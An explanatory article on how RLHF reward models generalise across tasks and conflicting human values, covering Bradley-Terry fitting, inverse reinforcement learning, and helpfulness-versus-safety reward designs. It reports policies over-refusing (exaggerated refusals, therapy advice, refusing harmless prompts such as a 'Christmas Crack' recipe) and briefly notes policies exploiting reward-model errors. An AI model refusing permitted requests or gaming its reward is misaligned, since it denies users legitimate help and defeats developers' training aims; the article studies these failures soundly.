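# One reward for many tasks and many people: how reward models generalise across different tasks and conflicting human values

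## The problem: many tasks, many people, one score

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The scores come from a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome or response that training tries to maximise. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing actions or, in a language model, replies to prompts. For a board game, the reward function can be written in one line, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A chatbot needs a reward function for "a good answer to whatever someone might ask", and nobody knows how to write that in one line.

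People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they cannot say what makes an answer good in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability. Developers collect human judgements of responses and train a reward model to predict how people would judge a response. This model stands in for the reward function, and developers then train the language model, called the policy, to score well on its predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Post-training also uses verifiable rewards, which are computed automatically, for example by comparing a response with a known answer or running a program's tests.

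*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as compressing human preferences into one score that applies everywhere. The same reward model may score a poem, a summary and an explanation of a point of law, after learning from dozens of people who disagree with one another. The question is when one score can represent all these tasks and preferences, and what is lost when it can't.

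### From comparisons to a trained policy

Much later work builds on the recipe behind InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI made from its earlier GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team used these comparisons to train the reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Finally, the policy (the language model being trained) wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored them, and the training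 algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

To get from rankings to numbers, the method needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model: the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. For a prompt *x* and two responses *A* and *B*,

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

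Fitting the reward model means choosing *r* so that the labellers' actual choices come out as likely as possible. In practice the training minimises a loss, averaged over all comparisons, in which *w* is the response the labeller chose and *l* the one the labeller turned down:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,w) - r(x,l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives *A* a score of 2 and *B* a score of 1. The gap of 1 means the predicted chance that a labeller picks *A* is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If the labeller picks *A*, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller picks *B*, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap almost three times as strongly. The two effects balance when 73% of the labels favour *A*. A gap of 0 would mean a 50% chance of picking *A*, a gap of 2 would mean 88% and a gap of 3 would mean 95%.

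The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the labels just as well as 2 and 1. And because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, their choices don't show whether a poem that scores 5 is better than a proof that scores 4. The developer assumes a shared scale across tasks, or gets one as a side effect of using one network for everything.

Policy training then maximises

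$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big),$$

where π is the policy, *y* is a response it writes, and π_start is the model as it stood after the first step. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost on how far the trained policy moves from its starting point, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. That divergence is zero when two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they part ways. The number β sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues put the penalty in because a policy that chases an imperfect reward model too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. (Their full objective has one more term, which mixes in ordinary pretraining text so that the model keeps its older skills.)

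The size of β strongly affects how often the policy writes a response that only a minority preferred. At the optimum, the policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose *A* and *B* are the only two possible replies and the starting model wrote each of them half the time. With β at 1, the trained policy writes *A* 73% of the time, the same share as in the labels. With β at 0.1, the odds of *A* over *B* become e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1, so the policy will almost never write *B*, even though more than a quarter of the labels favoured it. Halpern and colleagues argue more generally that errors in combining people's views that look small in the reward model can become large once a policy optimises against it.

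### Differences between tasks, differences between people

OpenAI's customers sent in prompts for many kinds of task. By the labellers' count, nearly 46% asked for some kind of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for brainstorming and 4% asked for summaries. These tasks differ in what counts as a good answer and in how anyone could check it. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert contrasts a mathematics answer or a passing test, which can be correct, with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where one can only ask which people prefer. A general reward model has to score both kinds of task, combining accuracy, tone, format, length and taste into a single number.

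Differences of this sort can be hard for a reward model without being controversial. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on prompts calling for different styles, includes two prompts about what armed robbery is. One requests a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal reply. The other asks for an explanation to give teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a casual, wordy one. A reward model that always favours formal prose will get the second prompt wrong. There is no disagreement to settle here, because each prompt states what its writer wants. Four reward models built on 8-billion-parameter language models averaged between 65% and 70% on the benchmark. These models are small, and their errors seem to come from a lack of skill, which a model that used the prompt better could overcome.

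People can also disagree about responses to the same prompt. OpenAI's summary of its InstructGPT work, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), suggests giving more weight to a minority group's preferences when a text disproportionately affects that group. Suppose 100 labellers compare two versions of such a text, and the 90 from outside the group all prefer *A* while the 10 from inside it all prefer *B*. If every label counts equally, *A* leads by about 2.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If each of the ten counts nine times, the lead is zero, and above that weight *B* wins. A bigger reward model or more labels from the same population would estimate the 90-to-10 split more precisely, but someone would still have to choose the weights, and weighting every label equally is one such choice.

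Labellers give conflicting labels partly because they get tired and misread things, and partly because they want different things. The differences in what they want are called heterogeneous preferences. The usual reading of RLHF ignores them. It treats labellers as interchangeable instruments that measure one underlying quality with some error, so all conflict is noise that averaging removes. Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels cannot separate noise from heterogeneous preferences. A reward gap of 1 between *A* and *B* fits a crowd in which every labeller wavers and picks *A* 73% of the time, but it fits equally well if 73 people in 100 firmly want *A* and the other 27 firmly want *B*. With the second crowd, the reward model is in effect counting votes, and under ideal conditions its ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to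 a randomly drawn alternative. Ouyang and colleagues could not have told which crowd they had from most of their data, because only one contractor labelled most comparisons, for reasons of cost.

One mathematical argument for using a single number dates from 1947, when von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences obey a few axioms, such as being transitive (whoever prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*), then one utility function represents them. Lambert argues that labellers' preferences satisfy essentially none of the axioms, because they drift, depend on framing, and can be circular when the choice is complex. Even if every labeller's preferences did satisfy them, the theorem applies to only one person at a time. The best-known result for groups, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem from 1950, counts against a single score. It shows that no voting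 method can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a short list of fairness conditions.

Telling the reward model who is asking could turn differences between people into differences between prompts. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) takes this approach, giving each type of person their own reward function and trying to infer a newcomer's from a handful of their comparisons. This seems to remove much of the conflict when each person receives their own reply and the reply affects nobody else. It helps less with the minority-group text, which other people will read. Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested models that adapt to particular groups, but noted that such models might still affect the wider society, so someone would still have to decide whose preferences to build in.

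### New responses, new prompts, new people

The labels cover a tiny part of what a reward model will have to score. Halpern and colleagues list three ways it must generalise: from the responses people judged to other responses, from the collected prompts to other prompts, and from the labellers to the wider population.

As soon as policy training starts, the policy changes and begins to write responses that no labeller has seen. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, most of what the reward model scores at this stage lies outside its training data. The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy close to the model it started from, but this also limits how much the policy can improve.

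The standard measure of generalisation is accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it as the share of comparisons unseen in training on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher, with a tie counting as half. An unseen comparison can still use a prompt that appeared in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares itself with eight earlier tests, or parts of tests, and marks only one of the eight as using unseen prompts. High scores on the older benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence about new tasks than they might appear.

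The classic evidence on how reward models generalise to new people comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the labellers left out, against 72.4% on the training labellers. Both figures are close to the rate at which two training labellers agreed with each other, about 73%. The drop of less than three points is encouraging, but the groups were similar. All five came from one team, which OpenAI had screened, given the same written instructions and supported in the same chat room. Most of the labellers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI said that more work was needed on broader groups and on inputs where people disagree.

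Average accuracy also doesn't show whose preferences a reward model gets wrong. A model that scores 70% might be wrong now and then for everybody, or it might be right nearly every time for a majority and wrong nearly every time for the same minority.

### Pooling and splitting

A developer could train a separate reward model for each task or group of people, but each model would have little data to learn from. About 2% of the customer prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model asked for information to be extracted from a text. If that share held across all 33,000 prompts, a reward model for extraction alone would have had about 600 prompts to learn from, and a separate one for each of the 40 labellers would have had about 15. A shared reward model learns from all the data, and what it learns about clarity or relevance on one task can carry over to others, including tasks that nobody labelled.

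*GRAM* (2025) offers a practical case for sharing one reward model across tasks. Its model trains first on prompts and responses without preference labels, then on human comparisons. Developers can use it as is or adapt it with a little data from their own task. Built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it beat an ordinary scoring model by 11.0 points of average accuracy on the first RewardBench test, and a plain generative reward model (one that writes out its judgement) by 5.1. Those gains are evidence that broad training helps across tasks. They are little evidence of how well the model handles disagreement between people, because the benchmark records a single right choice for each pair of responses.

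A separate reward for each task or group can fit it closely, and some tasks need no trained reward model because a rule can check the answer. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, reports that trained reward models transfer between tasks but need expensive preference data and are prone to exploitation, while rewards without a trained model are simpler and usually more stable but tend to work for only one task. Rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a prompt, fall between these two kinds of reward.

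Training one policy on separate rewards also requires combining them. A mathematics checker that returns 0 or 1 and a reward model whose scores might run from −4 to 6 have no natural common scale, and neither do the rewards of two groups who want opposite things from the same reply. Whoever combines the rewards has to choose how much weight to give each one. These weights are explicit, whereas those in a pooled reward model are implicit in the mix of its training data, but making them explicit does not make them easier to choose.

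The nine cases below begin with how several tasks can help reveal one person's reward. They then cover the conflict between helpful and harmless answers, how a single reward model handles disagreement, and how much worse off this can leave people. The remaining cases cover separate rewards for groups and individuals, scorers that write their own criteria, rubrics, separate rewards for each family of tasks, and people whose values change.

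## Inferring one person's reward from several tasks

If an AI system serves only one person, whose preferences don't change, there is no disagreement to settle, but the developer still has to infer that person's reward function. Having many tasks helps because each can reveal something about the reward function that the others don't.

The standard tool is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The learner watches a person act in a known environment and assumes that the person acts at least roughly optimally. The environment consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell called the main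 difficulty degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

### Why one environment fits many rewards

Some of these reward functions are trivial. If every state pays zero, every action is optimal, so that reward fits anything. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the best behaviour either, and nor does adding the same constant to each of them. A less obvious change is potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* with

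$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The person loses on leaving a state with a high Φ whatever they gained on entering it. Over a whole path, the additions sum to −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every path from there. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other change except rescaling can alter the best behaviour.

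Behaviour in a single known environment determines the reward even less fully. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed how much remains undetermined in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, for a person who chooses better actions more often but not always. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function consists of *nk* numbers. The person's choices provide only *n*(*k* − 1), because the *k* probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves *n* numbers undetermined, one for each state. An action can be attractive because it gives a high reward immediately or because it leads to a good state, and behaviour in one environment can't separate the two.

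A person walks across a garden two rows deep and three columns wide, from the top-left cell to a goal in the top-right cell. The cell between them is a flower bed. Each step onto plain ground has a reward of −1, the step onto the goal has a reward of 0, and stepping on the flowers has an unknown reward of −*b*. Without discounting, the route through the bed has a total reward of −*b*, and the route around it along the bottom row has a total of −3. The person walks around, so *b* is at least 3. But 5 and 20 fit equally well, and watching more walks in the same garden won't show which is right.

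Suppose the same person is now in a garden five rows deep, where a fence runs down the middle column, with the flower bed at its top end and a gap at the bottom. Walking round carries a penalty of 9, so the person will cut through the flowers if *b* is 5 but still walk round if *b* is 20. A robot that had settled on 5 in the first garden, when the true value was 20, would trample the bed in the second.

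A second environment can also expose shaping. In the small garden with *b* at 5, suppose we add a bonus of 2 for the action "down" from the top row and a penalty of 2 for the action "up" from the bottom row. The total penalty for walking round is still 3, so behaviour stays the same. Now suppose the last step up to the goal is icy, so that it fails half the time and takes two tries on average. A failed try carries the usual penalty of 1, so the true total for walking round rises to 4, still less than 5. With the added bonus and penalty, though, the walker gains 2 once and loses 2 twice on average, so the total seems to be 6 and the best route seems to run through the flowers. The change would have stayed harmless if the added penalty had applied to moving up a row rather than to trying.

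Cao and colleagues proved that a person's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines their reward function up to a constant, provided that the reward depends only on states and actions and that the learner knows how noisy the person's choices are. Behaviour under two different discount factors can also determine it to the same degree. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked matrix-rank condition for this, and adds that behaviour in several environments can sometimes be enough to train an optimal agent for a new one even when the reward remains ambiguous.

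These guarantees depend a lot on how simple the reward is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that if the reward also depends on where an action leads, a reward learned in one environment can take practically any value in another, wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between the two. For example, nobody slipped in the first garden, so we can't learn from walks there how much the person minds slipping.

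### Corrections over a stream of tasks

Most tasks come with a stated goal that leaves out other things the person cares about. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into two parts. The agent knows the task reward *R*, which covers the stated goal, such as completing a parallel parking manoeuvre. A hidden reward θ, the same in every task, covers what the person always cares about, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The person wants behaviour that maximises θ + *R*.

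The known reward *R* sets a scale for measuring the hidden reward θ. Doubling θ while keeping *R* fixed changes the balance between them, so the difference will show up in some task. Amin and colleagues proved that two hidden rewards produce the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt, as in InstructGPT, don't provide such a common scale across tasks.

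Tasks can arrive in any order, even one that an adversary picks. Each goes as follows:

1. The agent sees the environment and the task reward, and proposes a policy.
2. The person compares it with their own best policy. If it falls short by no more than a tolerance ε, they do nothing.
3. If it falls short by more than ε, the agent has made a mistake, and the person shows it their own best policy. (Strictly, the agent only needs to know what share of discounted time that policy spends in each state.)

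However many tasks arrive, the agent makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes. Here *d* is the number of unknown values in θ, which is one fewer than the number of states, since a constant makes no difference and one state's value can therefore be zero. With eleven states, hidden values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 corrections. A tolerance ten times stricter adds about 500.

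The proof tracks a shrinking region of candidate rewards. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every θ still possible, and acts as if its centre *c* were the truth. Write *x* for the time shares of the agent's policy and *x*\* for those of the person's. The agent chose the best policy for *c*, so (*c* + *R*)·(*x*\* − *x*) is at most zero. It made a mistake, so (θ + *R*)·(*x*\* − *x*) is more than ε. Subtracting one from the other removes the task reward:

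$$(\theta - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \varepsilon.$$

The agent knows *c*, *x* and *x*\*, so it can now tell which side of a plane through the centre contains the true θ. It discards the other half and encloses the rest in the smallest possible ellipsoid. Each time, the volume falls by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(*d* + 1))), or at least 4.4% for ten unknowns. But no correction removes a candidate within ε/2 of the truth in every coordinate, so the volume has a lower limit. The formula gives the number of such reductions that fit between the starting volume and that limit.

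This is a strong result for so few assumptions about the tasks, but it limits only the number of mistakes, not how late they happen or how much harm each one does. An agent might handle a million tasks well and then box in a neighbour, because no earlier task had tested how it treats neighbours. It may also never learn θ, because if the same task arrives every day, it can keep copying the first demonstration.

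Amin and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, any method must make a number of mistakes that grows at least like *d* log(1/ε). They also treated the more realistic case where the person shows a single run of behaviour rather than a whole policy. The person starts from the state where the agent went wrong, since a run from the beginning might never get there. The agent must then average a batch of corrections before each cut, and the upper limit on its mistakes grows roughly like *d*²/ε².

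Everything gets much cheaper if the agent may choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues' construction gives each state two actions: stay there, or leave for a reference state worth zero. The agent sets a known task reward for each state and watches whether the person stays. If they stay, the hidden value and the task reward add up to at least zero. If they leave, the sum is at most zero. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state at once. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven demonstrations locate every hidden value to within 0.01, for ten states or ten thousand. (The person's effort does grow, since each demonstration has to cover every state.)

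An earlier paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), reached a similar logarithmic count by letting the learner choose how actions lead from state to state. It also considered a learner that must pick from a fixed set of environments, which seems closer to practice because nobody can build a new environment for every question about a driver. Picking the most informative environment at each step is then within logarithmic factors of optimal.

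### Choosing environments to teach in

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider the same choice from the teacher's side in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Their teacher already knows the reward, a weighted sum of known features such as distance to the goal or contact with lava, and tries to convey the weights using few environments and little feedback. The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison of two paths, a correction to the robot's path, or an emergency stop. If the teacher is flawless, all of these reduce to inequalities between paths, just as walking round the flower bed showed that *b* was at least 3.

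Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if the paths there don't vary in some combination of features that matters elsewhere. For example, feedback in a garden with no flowers can't provide any information about *b*. The best kind of feedback also depends on how much is available. With five pieces of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because each one ranks the chosen path above all its alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow them most, because the teacher can also rank two paths that no sensible person would take.

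Larian and colleagues' method lists every inequality that feedback in the training environments could reveal. It picks environments one at a time by how many new inequalities each adds, then picks feedback within them in the same way. They tested it on two sets of 50 layouts, one of six-by-six grids and one of lava mazes, keeping ten in each set for testing. All the layouts in a set shared one reward. They compared the method with an equal amount of feedback drawn at random across environments, over ten repetitions.

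On unseen grids, policies trained on the rewards learned this way performed as well as the optimal policy, whichever kind of feedback the teacher used. In the lava mazes, they performed almost as well as the optimal policy. Random feedback led to worse policies in both settings. With demonstrations alone, the method used 4.3 grid environments on average, compared with 5.2 for random feedback. With emergency stops in the lava mazes, it used 12.0, compared with 15.0 for random feedback.

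Random feedback also drew on several environments, so the gap measures only the benefit of choosing the feedback well. The theorem is better evidence that several environments are more useful than one. A person who could supply the weights needed to choose the lessons could also state them directly, so the experiment shows how good a lesson plan can be, but not how someone who can't state their own reward would find one.

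### Several kinds of feedback, one reward

A person may also give one learner several kinds of feedback without planning any of it. The learner then has to decide how much a star rating should count against a demonstration. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, treat every piece of feedback as noisy evidence about a single hidden reward. Each kind gets its own formula for how likely a person is to give that feedback if a particular reward is the true one:

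- For comparisons, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the total rewards of two stretches of behaviour.
- For demonstrations, actions with higher long-run value are more likely.
- For ratings, cut-off points divide total reward into grades.
- For stops, the chance that the person intervenes rises as the agent's errors accumulate.

Bayes' rule combines the feedback by multiplying the likelihoods with a prior over rewards. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so Baur and colleagues use variational inference, which approximates the result with the closest distribution from a simpler family. A neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state or action. Training adjusts this network to make all the feedback likely while staying near the prior. A second network estimates the long-run values needed for demonstrations and stops.

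This removes the need to weight each kind of feedback by hand. The learner must still assume how noisy each kind is, and those assumptions affect how much each kind counts.

Baur and colleagues simulated the feedback in three grid worlds and three standard control problems. They trained policies on the learned rewards and scored them on the true reward, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for a policy trained on the true reward. Their main experiment set the amount of each kind of feedback separately, so the learner with all four kinds had more data than the others. A second experiment fixed the total at 64 pieces of feedback in the grid worlds and 256 in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

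| Environment | Best single kind, separate allowances | All four, separate allowances | Best single kind, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Sparse-reward grid | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

In the grids, much of the advantage of using all four kinds of feedback seems to come from having more of it. When the total amount of feedback was equal, demonstrations plus ratings did best on the cliff grid, at 99.1. On the other two control problems, nearly every combination came close to 100. Mixing kinds of feedback can help, but which kinds are useful depends on the environment.

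The evidence for learning one reward jointly is stronger. When Baur and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and averaged the rewards, the resulting policy scored 54.9 on the cliff grid, compared with 100 for joint learning. Separately trained rewards can differ in scale and shaping, so their average may mean very little.

Joint learning also gave some protection against noisy feedback. When comparisons, ratings or stops were much noisier than the learner assumed, the mixture kept at least 90% of its score on the cliff and sparse-reward grids. With noisy demonstrations, it kept 38% on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse-reward grid.

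### Known features and a single person

Amin and colleagues' agent knows every state, and Larian and colleagues' learner knows every feature that matters. If the person also cares whether the flowers are rare, but no feature records rarity, more gardens won't teach the robot to treat rare flowers differently. Language model developers are in a worse position because they have no agreed list of what makes a reply good. Baur and colleagues use a neural network that can learn more flexible rewards, but they tested it only in small simulated worlds.

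Skalse and colleagues point out that human demonstrations are rarely optimal, and that the errors in them rarely match exactly the noise a learner assumes. Amin and colleagues' method is especially vulnerable to such errors, because one mistaken demonstration can make it discard the half of the region that contains the true reward, and it has no way to recover that half. The same thing can happen if the person's values change between tasks, since an old correction may rule out what the person now wants.

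When the behaviour comes from two people, there may be no single reward that explains it. Suppose the penalty *b* for stepping on the flowers is 5 for one person and 20 for the other. In the small garden both walk round, so their pooled behaviour looks like that of one consistent person. In the larger garden the first cuts through and the second walks round, and no single value of *b* makes both choices optimal. A learner that allows for noise, given equally many walks from each, would estimate *b* at about 9 and interpret the walks as one person choosing inconsistently.

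## Helpful and harmless: one reward model or two

One person's wishes can also conflict. Someone may want a chatbot to answer every question fully but never help anyone rob a bank, and for some prompts the best reply for one wish is the worst for the other. In April 2022, Anthropic trained a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In July 2023, Meta trained a separate reward model for each aim for its Llama 2 chat models and combined the two scores with a fixed rule.

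### Anthropic's single reward model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons from crowdworkers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The crowdworkers chatted with a language model and saw two possible replies at each turn. For helpfulness, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* reply, so training treated the other one as better. The team mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of a sample. The final data contained about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones.

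To see how far the aims conflicted, the team trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, each with 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. If it had learned nothing relevant, it would have scored about 50%, so it must have learned something that favoured the wrong reply. In a red-teaming conversation, the more harmful reply is often the one that does more of what the user asked, which a reward model trained on helpfulness has learned to favour.

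Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could do well on both. The exact mixture mattered less for larger models, across seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In another experiment, multiplying the harmlessness part of the training loss by 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward models may first classify the conversation and then score it accordingly, and that larger ones are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. Other aims were easier to combine. Adding comparisons of summaries to the training data did not reduce large reward models' accuracy on either summaries or conversations.

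A reward model that ranks both helpful and harmless replies well can still produce a policy that favours harmlessness over helpfulness. Early in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because a flat refusal is easy to learn and scores near the top for harmlessness, while helpfulness takes much longer to improve.

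The labels made this worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from there, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely what a good reply to a harmful request looks like, such as one that explains why the request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. Training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, and the team advised others to have labellers pick the better reply instead. Crowdworkers judged the policies trained on both aims to be very helpful and much less harmful than those trained on helpfulness alone.

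In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced all human labels for harmfulness with the judgments of an AI model, which assessed replies against a written list of principles. The goal was an assistant that is harmless without being evasive. *Constitutional AI* points out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

### Llama 2's two reward models

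Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in *Llama 2* because the two sometimes trade off, which can make it hard for one model to do well on both. They thought this tension might interfere with training a single model, because it would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better reply.

Meta's annotators made more than a million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to elicit unsafe behaviour and picked the safest reply, the opposite of Anthropic's procedure. The team left out safety comparisons where the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it expected safer replies to be better as well. Leaving these out may have removed some of the conflict between helpfulness and safety before training began.

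The helpfulness reward model was also trained on safety comparisons and public datasets, and about 10% of the safety reward model's training data concerned helpfulness. The table gives both models' accuracy on each other's test data, on the pairs where annotators called one reply "significantly better", and on Anthropic's comparisons.

| Test comparisons | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
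| Meta helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta safety, all pairs | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Meta helpfulness, "significantly better" | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Meta safety, "significantly better" | 89.9% | 94.3% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Each model did best on its own aim. The safety model trailed by 7 points on Meta's helpfulness data. The helpfulness model, which is closer to a pooled reward model because it was trained on a broad mixture, trailed by only 1.7 points on Meta's safety data. The comparison doesn't include a single model trained for both aims, so it can't show that two models are better than one. The better argument for two is that the developer can then decide openly how to combine the scores.

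### Weighted sums and thresholds

Both reward models gave scores between 0 and 1. Write *R*ₕ for helpfulness and *R*ₛ for safety. The team had tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe replies, and the combined score was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a tag, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies that scored below 0.15 were unsafe. But this threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe replies, so Meta also had to rely heavily on the tags.

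The team then rescaled the combined score in two steps. They first applied the logit, log(*R*/(1 − *R*)), which undoes the squeezing of scores into the range from 0 to 1. For example, scores of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.95 become −2.0, 0 and 2.9. They then whitened the scores, shifting and stretching them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Neither step changes which reply scores higher, but whitening keeps the rewards in proportion to the KL penalty, so a given β has a similar effect throughout training.

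A weighted sum can rank a different reply first. Suppose someone asks how to remove a stain in a prompt with no tag. Reply *A* is thorough but suggests mixing two cleaning products, which would produce a toxic gas. Reply *B* is vague and mostly sensible. Someone else asks how many headache tablets they can take. Reply *C* gives the standard dose with a warning, and reply *D* only tells them to ask a pharmacist. The scores here are invented.

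| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal weights | 60% weight on safety | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0.95 | 0.12 | **0.54** | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| *B* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| *C* | 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.75** | 0.72 | **0.90** |
| *D* | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.74 | **0.79** | 0.50 |

With equal weights, *A*'s helpfulness makes up for the toxic gas. Putting 60% of the weight on safety fixes that but makes the unhelpful *D* beat *C*. No fixed weight picks both *B* and *C*, because *B* wins only if safety gets more than 54% of the weight and *C* wins only if safety gets less than 51%. The threshold rule picks both, because extra safety doesn't raise the score once a reply to an untagged prompt is safe enough.

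Near the threshold, a small error in the safety model can matter a lot. If *A*'s safety score rose from 0.14 to 0.16, its reward would jump from 0.14 to 0.95. The rule also treats the two scales as interchangeable, so it can give the less safe of two equally useless replies the higher reward. If both have a helpfulness score of 0.05, a safe reply gets 0.05, while one with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14.

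The tags can matter even more. In an example from Touvron and colleagues, a reply explaining how Ponzi schemes work and how their organisers set them up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Under the rule, its reward is 0.98 if the prompt has no tag and 0.21 if it has one. The reward on tagged prompts doesn't depend on helpfulness, so a curt refusal that scores slightly higher for safety gets a higher reward than a careful, useful answer.

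Touvron and colleagues also tested how adding safety data affected the trained model. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and raised the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. Replies to risky prompts became much safer, and the average helpfulness score stayed flat. But the model also refused more harmless requests, which the average score did not show. Even with all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of prompts in the ordinary helpfulness test set. Such refusals were much more common on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

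### Limits and products

*Safe RLHF* (2023) also trains two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, but it sets a limit on average harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem, the policy should maximise the expected reward *r* while keeping the expected cost *c* at or below a threshold *d*. Training handles the limit by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\,\big]$$

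and adjusting λ as it goes, raising it when the policy causes too much harm and lowering it when there is room to spare. The developer chooses a tolerable level of harm, and training finds the weight.

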